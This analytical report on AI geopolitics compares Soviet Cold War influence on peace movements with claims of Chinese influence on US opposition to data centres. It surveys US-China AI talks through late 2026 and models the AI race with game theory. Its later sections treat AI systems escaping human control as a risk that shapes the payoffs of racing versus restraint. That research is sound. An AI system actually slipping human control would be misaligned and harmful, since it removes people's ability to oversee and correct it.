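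Realists had a better objection to the terms of the freeze, one that did not depend on any link between the KGB and Forsberg. In 1982 the Soviet Union already had its SS-20s in place, while NATO's missiles were still a year away. A freeze that bound both superpowers equally would have preserved a Soviet advantage in Europe, which helps explain why Brezhnev liked it.

Moscow did direct some smaller efforts. The State Department reports that high-level Soviet officials drafted the People's Appeal for Peace, a petition that American front groups circulated as a grassroots initiative. By February 1987 the organisers claimed more than 200,000 signatures. The department also called a tour by 55 Danish peace activists an active measure, because people at a World Peace Council congress had discussed the idea and Danish Communists had helped organise it. Fifteen of the travellers were Communists,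 but the other 40 may simply have wanted to stop nuclear tests in Nevada.

### Who steered whom?

Historians still argue about how much Moscow's efforts achieved in West Germany. In a 2009 article, Gerhard Wettig called the campaign against NATO's missiles the last Soviet offensive of the Cold War. He argued that Moscow and East Berlin worked through the West German Communists and their allies to hold the movement to a minimal consensus against the American missiles. Groups that otherwise disagreed could accept this position, which left Soviet missiles out of the movement's demands.

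Holger Nehring and Benjamin Ziemann replied in "Do All Paths Lead to Moscow?" that Wettig had mistaken Soviet intentions for results. They argue that the movement grew out of West German society, was varied enough to include churches, environmental groups and Social Democrats, and changed how people thought about security and democracy. They say Wettig repeats the accusations that the movement's opponents made at the time.

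The Krefeld Appeal supports Wettig on one point, since its organisers did leave out the SS-20. But communist party records are a poor guide to how much the parties achieved, because officials who spent money on a campaign had good reason to tell their superiors it was working. A better test of control is what happened when Western activists and Moscow disagreed.

Western peace groups and the Soviet authorities often disagreed. European Nuclear Disarmament, which the historian E. P. Thompson and others founded in 1980, wanted to remove nuclear weapons from all of Europe, from Poland to Portugal, and blamed both superpowers for the arms race. Its members also sought out independent activists in Eastern Europe. In December 1982 Yuri Zhukov, who headed the official Soviet Peace Committee, sent Western peace groups a letter accusing the organisation of trying to split the movement. The Soviet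 authorities also harassed citizens who formed an independent peace group in Moscow and put one of its founders, Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric hospital.

According to the State Department, Moscow spent years trying to discredit the idea that both superpowers were equally responsible. In April 1986 it reorganised the World Peace Council, partly to repair relations with West Europeans who refused to blame only the United States. Moscow would hardly have needed to do this if it had controlled the Western peace movement.

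The most ambitious claim about Soviet influence is that the KGB invented the theory of nuclear winter, which holds that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause worldwide famine. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, told the journalist Pete Earley that the KGB had done so to turn people against NATO's missiles. He had not taken part in such an operation and said he had read about it in KGB files. His claim remains uncorroborated, and the scientific record points to another origin. Paul Crutzen and John Birks published calculations about the smoke in 1982, and a group of American scientists that included Carl Sagan estimated the cooling a year later.

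Soviet propagandists used the theory of nuclear winter. Other scientists have since tested it with better climate models and still disagree about how severe the cooling would be. Even if Tretyakov was right about the KGB's motives, only such research can show how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay in the atmosphere.

### Influence in the other direction

Contacts between Western activists and Soviet officials could also change Soviet policy. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives evidence of this from Soviet records and interviews. One of his cases is International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, led by the American cardiologist Bernard Lown and Yevgeny Chazov, a doctor who treated Soviet leaders. Lown used his connection to Chazov to press Mikhail Gorbachev to stop nuclear tests, and Evangelista credits such contacts with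 helping to bring about and prolong the Soviet test moratorium that began in August 1985. The State Department report describes the same organisation as one Moscow tried to manipulate but did not directly control.

In 1986 Soviet officials let American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up earthquake detectors near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev had feared that official inspectors would spy, but these scientists did not represent a government, which may have made them easier to admit. Evangelista also argues that Western and Soviet scientists helped persuade Gorbachev that he could cut missiles without first getting limits on Reagan's planned missile defence. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand for such limits as a condition of an agreement on missiles in Europe, and he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that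 December.

These contacts needed a Soviet leader who would listen. Scientists and doctors from both countries had been meeting for decades, but they achieved much more once Gorbachev was in power. He also had economic reasons to cut military spending, and NATO had deployed American missiles that he could bargain to remove. Realists can fairly say the West got the treaty after refusing to restrain itself alone. But Evangelista's evidence helps explain why Moscow accepted inspections it had long resisted, which Western firmness doesn't explain.

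### The charge against opponents of AI

Donald Trump revived the accusation in September 2026. After Amodei had called for a slowdown, Trump wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it. He did not say who was conspiring or offer any evidence in the text, which appears in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already dismissed worries about data centres' water use as "propaganda by our adversaries", according to Hindustan Times' *Upset About Data Centers?*.

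House Republicans had made the accusation more formally in June, when three chairmen on the Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI to look into evidence that they said "strongly suggests" foreign campaigns to slow American AI. The committee's *Chairmen Guthrie, Joyce, and Latta Request Investigation of Foreign Adversaries’ Efforts* cites a report from the Bitcoin Policy Institute and another from Power the Future, a group that promotes fossil fuels.

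Much of this evidence is thin. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-datacenter sentiment as a Chinese psyop* reports that Power the Future compared campaign material from Virginia, Wisconsin and Georgia and found the wording about water, energy and bills "too similar to be coincidental". But people with the same complaint often use the same words, and they can copy each other's leaflets online. The Bitcoin Policy Institute wrote of a panel on AI's threat to human existence, which Senator Bernie Sanders held at the Capitol with the Chinese academics Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, "The fact that this panel happened at all is itself telling." Evangelista studied this kind of contact, including public meetings between scientists from rival countries, and found that influence could run both ways.

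Companies have found better evidence. In June OpenAI banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China and appeared to be running covert influence operations about American AI policy. OpenAI named one group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, posed as Americans and produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In August the social media company X found a network of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026), an article on the conservative, pro-Trump site RedState, reports both findings.

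OpenAI needs data centres and has an interest in discrediting their opponents, but its claims were fairly restrained. It said the operators had exploited existing disputes, and it did not claim that foreigners directed ordinary opposition. Only about 200 of the accounts that X found, or one in a thousand, were posting about data centres and electricity. The number of accounts also doesn't measure how many Americans read the posts or changed their minds.

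Two other House chairmen, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, wrote to the Treasury and the tax authorities on 22 September. They alleged that a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire living in Shanghai, had moved $278 million into American advocacy groups. They also cited a report linking the Party for Socialism and Liberation, which they connect to the network, to 21 local campaigns against data centres in 14 states. If the network hid foreign money, the authorities have good reason to investigate. But the $278 million covers all of the network's support for American groups, so it doesn't show how much was spent opposing data centres, just as the CIA's $3.3 billion figure didn't show how much was spent on peace marches.

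When The Western Journal published *Congressmen Allege 'Foreign Influence Campaigns' Are Behind Data Center Revolt* in June, no federal agency had reached a verified conclusion about Chinese influence, and the FBI would not say whether it was investigating. Smith and Moolenaar were still asking for an investigation in late September.

Domestic reasons explain much of the opposition to AI data centres. The Straits Times' *China 'could not be happier'* (2026) reports a July Fox News poll in which 70 percent of respondents, and 60 percent of Republicans, opposed building one in their area. On the same day that Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" about the movement, Vice President Vance said that probably 99 percent of the backlash came from places where data centres raised electricity costs.

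### What the comparison can support

The Chinese posts that OpenAI described were about electricity bills, so they are poor evidence that Beijing is spreading fear of losing control of AI. Chinese officials have publicly taken the opposite line on AI to the one Soviet officials took on the bomb. Suslov told communist parties to warn the world about a coming war, whereas Beijing called Amodei's warning fearmongering. China could still be secretly encouraging warnings about superintelligence while condemning them in public, but anyone who claims this needs evidence.

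Evidence that a foreign government directs a group would have to show more than contact. The KGB had contacts in the American freeze movement, but the FBI found that the KGB did not control it. Investigators would need to find that the government chose the group's demands, or that the group changed them when the government's line changed. The People's Appeal for Peace meets that standard because Soviet officials wrote it. European Nuclear Disarmament plainly does not, since Moscow attacked it for its demands.

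The terms of a demand matter more to a government deciding how to respond than who is pleased by it. Sanders has proposed a moratorium on AI data centres in the United States, which would restrain American companies and leave Chinese ones free to build. Realists can object to that even if all its supporters are Americans worried about electricity bills. They would need a different argument against a limit that bound both countries and that each could verify. If the warnings about losing control of AI are correct, Americans would be in the same danger whether or not Beijing welcomed them.

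## What Washington and Beijing have done about AI

The Soviet cases are only indirect evidence about China, but American and Chinese officials have been negotiating about AI itself since May 2024. They have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans involved in decisions about the use of force, but neither government has agreed to slow any AI development.

### One sentence in a year

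The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, ended without a joint statement. The Americans complained that China misused AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, concedes that the session produced no significant results, though he thinks it helped identify risks that needed more work.

That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan recalls that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though hardly any reasonable person would argue the opposite. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar wording in international bodies, so China distanced itself somewhat from Moscow by agreeing.

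The promise not to put machines in charge of nuclear weapons required little of either government, since neither was known to want this, but it may still have had some substance. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and think automation might appeal to a weaker state that is losing ground. China has far fewer warheads than the United States, so it gave up an option it might one day have wanted. Neither country can check that the other has kept the promise.

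In July 2025 the two governments published rival AI plans. The Trump administration's plan, *Winning the Race*, promised to remove regulations that held American companies back. Three days later Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Most of its 13 points are about spreading AI, through measures such as shared infrastructure, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The plan also calls for testing AI systems for risks and sharing information about threats, but sets no limit on what anyone may build.

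Xi promoted China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in South Korea. He said it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Trump had already flown home, and his government rejected attempts to regulate AI through international bodies.

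### The incident channel

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and officials then prepared for talks on AI in September. The Americans suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress cites. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. The broadcaster asked the United States to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to prove that any rules bound American companies too. It also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could do serious harm.

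The first condition turns the objection about divergent interests into a negotiating demand. Chinese officials suspected that Washington would label as dangerous anything China was about to do well. The demand is reasonable, but it also lets Beijing refuse any limit by calling that limit a form of competition.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, which would next meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Trump said America was "not going to be putting on brakes".

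Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. These details matter because a warning can reveal secrets. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network, a useful warning would have to describe how they got in, and American officials might prefer to keep that method for themselves. Crisis lines between the two countries also have a mixed record. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

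The Center for American Progress had proposed five results for the September talks. The summit produced the emergency channel and a deadline for the next exchange. The outcomes the White House announced did not include a definition of a genuine security threat, a promise to publish research on controlling AI, or a joint statement about losing control of it.

The two governments used different names for the dialogue. According to the White House, both had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. But The Express Tribune reported that the Chinese government's statement called the new body the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to check American claims about what China has accepted against China's published statements.

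Scott Bessent, who led the American side, was more specific about the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. This would involve less cooperation than the joint testing that the Chinese post had raised, but it would give each country methods it could use at home without slowing down.

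### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

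These are different rules. If humans must take part in every military decision, drones are not allowed to choose targets alone. If the rule covers only major actions, a commander could launch an operation and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Bessent also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than the "human control" over nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi had affirmed, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may not be in control.

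The military agreement did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi had asked the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents both versions. The fuller Chinese account relayed by HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* adds that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on these risks, but its passage on AI does not mention armed forces.

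Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, since leaders often agree on things in private that their officials leave out of a summary. But one side can easily disown a promise that only the other has described in public, on television. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

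Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies. He said that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on AI's advice. The same risk applies to American commanders, so a vague promise could fail even if both leaders meant it.

Taken literally, Xi's wording is broader than Bessent's because it would cover an AI system that escaped from a civilian laboratory. Xi had used similar language when he opened the World AI Cooperation Organization earlier in 2026. But Chinese writers use "loss of control" in many senses, as Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted, so Xi and Amodei may have different dangers in mind.

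The Center for American Progress argues that an AI system causing chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, which gives the party a selfish reason to worry about AI risk. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders trust their control over their own companies but fear that an American company will rush out a dangerous model. This is an inference about what Chinese leaders believe, but if it is right, they have a motive realists can accept for seeking cooperation.

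### Chips, copying and "globalist regulation"

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule on advanced chips. Washington had already restricted which chips companies could sell to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the owner ships nothing to the customer.

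Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide Chinese companies with a large amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast chips calculate. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 cut-down H100s, so the limit is low enough to affect training on that scale.

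Companies cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already abroad, because a data centre that begins serving Chinese customers on this scale must get permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences. American companies operating there are exempt if they report every month, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

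The US rule restricting China's remote access to AI chips could affect Chinese AI far more than anything the diplomats agreed to. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented foreign computing could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). But the rule may not survive a legal challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the Commerce Department had supported a bill granting it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power under existing law.

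The department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Bessent's Treasury was therefore negotiating with Beijing about AI risks while helping to cut Chinese companies off from computing power. He saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

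China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi went to the airport to greet Trump, breaking almost five decades of precedent, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. One economist thought Xi wanted to keep export controls from escalating further by staying on good terms with Trump. Competition did not prevent the talks and may have given Beijing a reason to continue them.

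The two governments also disagree about copying AI models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. White House officials then accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models by training on their outputs without permission. In September the administration issued a cybersecurity warning about the practice.

Washington placed tighter restrictions on some American models than on Chinese ones. The Center for American Progress reports that the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The government exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for reviewing new systems after American technology companies opposed restricting them. Realists could fairly call this unilateral restraint on sales,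 but the measures delayed customers' access without requiring the companies to stop training better models.

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would "control or stifle" AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts these remarks with Xi's call for human control. The two leaders differed in tone, but Xi did not propose limiting China's own models either.

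Four days earlier, the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American-led group. China has its own group, the World AI Cooperation Organization. The two groups resemble the "bounded orders" that Mearsheimer expects each power to build for its own side.

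### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American officials justify much of this competition by saying that China is racing too. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI governance, disputes one version of this claim in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026), namely that China is trying to reach superintelligence before the United States and turn it into lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

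They add that China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and that its public statements and behavior do not clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They think some Americans believe in the race and others may be exaggerating it on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more than the public and profit from policies meant to counter a foreign threat.

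Chinese policy gives Ó hÉigeartaigh some support. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan to put AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. It targets more than 70 percent adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. If Beijing expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power within a few years, it would probably also set goals for the most capable models.

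China's conduct on chips supports the same conclusion. Washington allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China may buy, but Bessent said few orders had come because the Chinese were trying to build their own chips, though he thought they were probably many years behind. If he is right, China is accepting less computing power now to avoid depending on the United States later, which is a strange choice for a country in a short race to superintelligence.

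Some Chinese companies do say they are pursuing the supposed goal of the AI race. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company is aiming for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in AI and cloud computing over three years. Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business, but American executives who make such statements have products to sell too.

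Chinese companies have also made some effort to get better chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow them to buy. He posted this on social media as his own research, so it needs confirmation. Even if he is right, it would not show that the state had ordered a race, because companies want powerful chips for ordinary commercial reasons.

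Beijing's silence is also limited evidence that it has no secret AI project, since the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme. A secret Chinese project would need many advanced chips and a lot of electricity, which would make it harder to hide than a laboratory. But officials could also quietly help private companies move faster without starting a separate project.

On this evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Americans supplied most of the story about a race between states for superintelligence and dominance. But "almost entirely" is too strong for the race for superintelligence itself, because the head of one of China's largest technology companies has publicly adopted superintelligence as a goal. China also competes openly for leadership in AI, as Xi has said, and a country can want better models than its rival's without believing in superintelligence.

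Ordinary competition is enough to limit an American slowdown, because Chinese companies could use the time to catch up, whatever Xi thinks about superintelligence. Bessent could therefore be right that China won't pause, even if China is not racing. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does weaken the claim that Beijing would reject any limit because it is already committed to winning. If China is not seeking superintelligence, it would give up little by promising not to build it.

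That opening may not last, since the chip rule gives Chinese leaders another reason to think Washington is trying to keep them permanently behind. But Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing sales of the H200, so its conduct does not consistently fit the idea of a race either.

### Confirmation or first step

Realists can say they expected this record. The United States and China have made agreements that require them to give up little, while Washington restricts China's access to chips and Beijing threatens to retaliate. Offensive realists in particular would expect such shallow cooperation. In thirty months, neither country has accepted a joint limit on training, computing power or the release of a model.

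Neither government offered a deeper agreement, and the record doesn't show that fear of cheating was the reason. Trump opposed regulating AI both at home and through international bodies, so he would probably have rejected even a limit that China was certain to keep. His views explain the lack of an American offer at least as well as anarchy does. The record also can't show whether China would exploit American restraint in training AI, because the United States has not restrained itself there.

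People who see these agreements as a first step can point to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August, and agreed to limit their missile launchers in 1972. But the hotline did not cause the later treaties, and first steps often produce no further agreements. The delegations that met in Geneva in 2024 did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

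Diplomacy has sped up since then. Officials took more than a year to agree on a single sentence about nuclear weapons, but only about four months after the Beijing summit to agree on the incident channel. But nine years passed between the hotline and the first limit on missiles, and Amodei fears a dangerous swarm of AI agents within a year. If he is right, governments that move cautiously through a series of small agreements could reach the important limits too late.

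Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They still had to settle tariff cuts and their trade truce. On AI, they had not yet put the military promise in writing or told their officials which incidents to report.

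## How the risk of losing control changes the choice

When Bessent says that America can't pause because China won't, he treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither defected. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same structure in the common argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". Whether the race has that structure depends largely on the chance that racing ends in loss of control. Rendall and colleagues call any analysis of an AI race that ignores this possibility "drastically incomplete".

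### When racing pays

Suppose a government values joint restraint at 60, winning the race at 100, losing it at −50 and loss of control at −1,000. These numbers are illustrative, and different ones would change every threshold that follows. Suppose also that a state racing alone wins unless its AI escapes control, and that two racing states have even odds of winning.

If there is no chance of losing control, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing is worth 100 against a rival that holds back, while holding back as well is worth 60. If the rival races, racing is worth 25 (the average of 100 and −50) and holding back is worth −50. Both states therefore race and get 25 each, though each would have got 60 if both had held back. On these assumptions, realists are right that wanting joint restraint is not enough to produce it.

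Now let p be the chance that a race ends in loss of control. Against a rival that holds back, racing pays only if

100(1 − p) − 1000p > 60

so p must be below 40/1100, or about 3.6 percent. At 2 percent, racing alone is worth 78, and a selfish government would break an agreement if it could. At 5 percent it is worth only 45, and the same government would keep the agreement for as long as it expected its rival to.

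A government that thought loss of control less terrible would accept more risk. If it valued that outcome at −100, it would race up to a p of 20 percent. If it valued it at −50, the same as defeat, the limit would be about 27 percent. Treating the two as equally bad is roughly the attitude of the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red", and the opposite of Arthur Compton's preference for defeat over extinction. A government that valued loss of control at −10,000, perhaps because it counted the generations who would never be born, would stop racing at a p of 0.4 percent.

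The terms of a treaty matter too. If joint restraint left the government in a weak position and was worth only 20, racing would be the better choice as long as the risk of losing control was below about 7.3 percent. The objection that states' interests diverge therefore raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The risk of war, by contrast, weakens the case for racing. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race could provoke a war, and if that war would be about as bad as loss of control, its probability counts towards the same 3.6 percent limit.

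### How much trust restraint needs

Suppose p is above 3.6 percent and is the same whether one state races or both do. A government whose rival is racing then faces the same danger whether or not it races too, so it may as well try to win. The game is then the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states hold back and one where both race, because in either case neither state gains by changing course alone.

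The table shows how much one government values each outcome. The last column shows how likely a rival must be to hold back before the government does better by holding back too.

| p | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60 | 78 | 4.5 | −69 | Racing always pays |
| 5% | 60 | 45 | −26 | −98 | 83% |
| 10% | 60 | −10 | −78 | −145 | 49% |
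| 20% | 60 | −120 | −180 | −240 | 25% |

If the risk of losing control is 5 percent, a government has to be about 83 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same, and few realists would be that sure of China. If the risk is 20 percent, the government can hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, because racing against a rival that had stopped would lower its payoff by 180, while holding back against a rival that raced would lower it by only 60. Inspections too weak to support a treaty at 5 percent could therefore be good enough at 20 percent.

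### When the rival will race anyway

If a rival is certain to race and joining in doesn't change p, the example fully supports the realists, because racing is better than holding back unless disaster is certain.

The answer can change if a second racer makes the race more dangerous. Suppose a rival racing alone has a 10 percent chance of losing control. Staying out is then worth 0.9 × (−50) + 0.1 × (−1000) = −145. If joining in raises the chance to 20 percent, racing is worth 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × (−1000) = −180, so the government does better to stay out and probably lose. Staying out is the better choice whenever joining in would raise the chance above about 16.6 percent. Restraint can therefore serve a state's selfish interest even when its rival offers nothing in return.

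This case for unilateral restraint is fragile because it requires joining the race to add nearly seven percentage points to the risk, and loss of control to be far worse than defeat. If the government valued loss of control at −100, joining would have to raise p from 10 to 64 percent before staying out was better. If it thought loss of control was no worse than defeat, it would always race.

Joining the race might even make it safer. Suppose a Chinese project had a 10 percent chance of losing control and an American one had a 4 percent chance. If each were equally likely to win, p would fall to 7 percent when the United States joined, and racing would be a much better choice. People who want the United States to win because it would be more careful are making this argument. It fails if competition makes both countries careless, for example because China responds to an American project by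 testing less.

### The same choice in published models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, also find that the game changes with the risk, despite their title. In their model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses between a careful pace and a faster one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that stays careful while its rival speeds up still has a chance x of being first, though x is less than one half. If either country speeds up, both pay an expected cost c. They face a prisoner's dilemma if

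(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up alone. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25 percent, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 1,000, an added 2 percent chance of one cancels that gain. Above 2 percent, a country that speeds up alone expects to lose by it, so mutual care is as stable as a mutual race.

If the rival speeds up, a country faces c whether or not it races, so c doesn't affect its choice. Abraham and colleagues point out that racing is therefore always the best response to a racing rival in this model, but they acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger. With the same numbers, a country would do better to stay careful if its own acceleration added more than 20 to the expected harm.

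They also consider a longer game in which AGI arrives at an unpredictable time and both countries profit from lesser AI until then. Let h be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and let T be the net temptation, the gain from speeding up alone minus c. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual care is stable when it earns a country at least T(1 − h)/h more per round than speeding up alone would. If T is 10, the required margin is about 1.1 when h is 90 percent and 10 when h is 50 percent, so restraint is easier while AGI seems far off. But mutual care would rarely earn a country more than speeding up alone, so this condition is hard to meet at all. If the countries can instead punish a defection by racing from then on, and AGI still seems distant, mutual care is stable as long as both earn more from it than from both racing. That is easier to believe, though punishment requires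 each country to notice when the other speeds up.

Roussel and colleagues set the risk of losing control from a racing winner at 15 percent and ask how bad that loss must be for a mutual pause to be stable. They use a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and, in their winner-takes-all case, a safe defeat is worth 0. If the two states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, a mutual pause is stable when loss of control is worth less than about −1.6. The −1,000 in the example above converts to about −6.3 on this scale, which gives a trust dilemma. A value of −100 converts to −0.3, and both states race.

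Under their formulas, a state also pauses when its rival races once loss of control is worse than about −8.9, but only because a pause in their model is not a complete stop.

RAND has since published another model, in which risks such as misuse and misalignment build up over time. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

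### How competition affects the risk

The payoff example treats p as fixed, but p also depends on how hard states compete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this that later researchers have built on. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins without causing a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

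If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that is lower. With two teams and µ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when e is 1 and zero when e is 0.5. With five teams and both µ and e equal to 1, it is 80 percent.

In the payoff example, defeat is 150 below victory and loss of control is 1,100 below it, which corresponds to an enmity (e) of about 0.14 in this model. Two teams with those values and a µ of 1 would take full precautions. If they valued loss of control at −100, e would be 0.75 and the chance of disaster 33 percent. At −50, e would be 1 and the chance 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, which would describe teams that preferred a disaster to a rival's success.

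They also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, an e of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give a risk of zero when nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when each knows both. A leader that can see a rival close behind will take less care over safety to stay ahead. This is a problem for supporters of inspections, since inspectors might reveal exactly how close the race is.

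*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows that the result depends on how much luck matters. In the earlier model, the highest score always wins. Here the weaker side sometimes wins, and a number m, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead counts. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55 percent of the time if m is 1 and 98 percent if m is 20. When m is high, cutting corners is tempting and the race usually becomes more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, revealing each side's capability makes the race safer when m is below 6 and more dangerous above that. Inspections might therefore help most early, while nobody is sure which research will work.

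The atomic bomb is one of their illustrations. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily to build a bomb quickly. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so growing certainty about the physics only partly explains the change.

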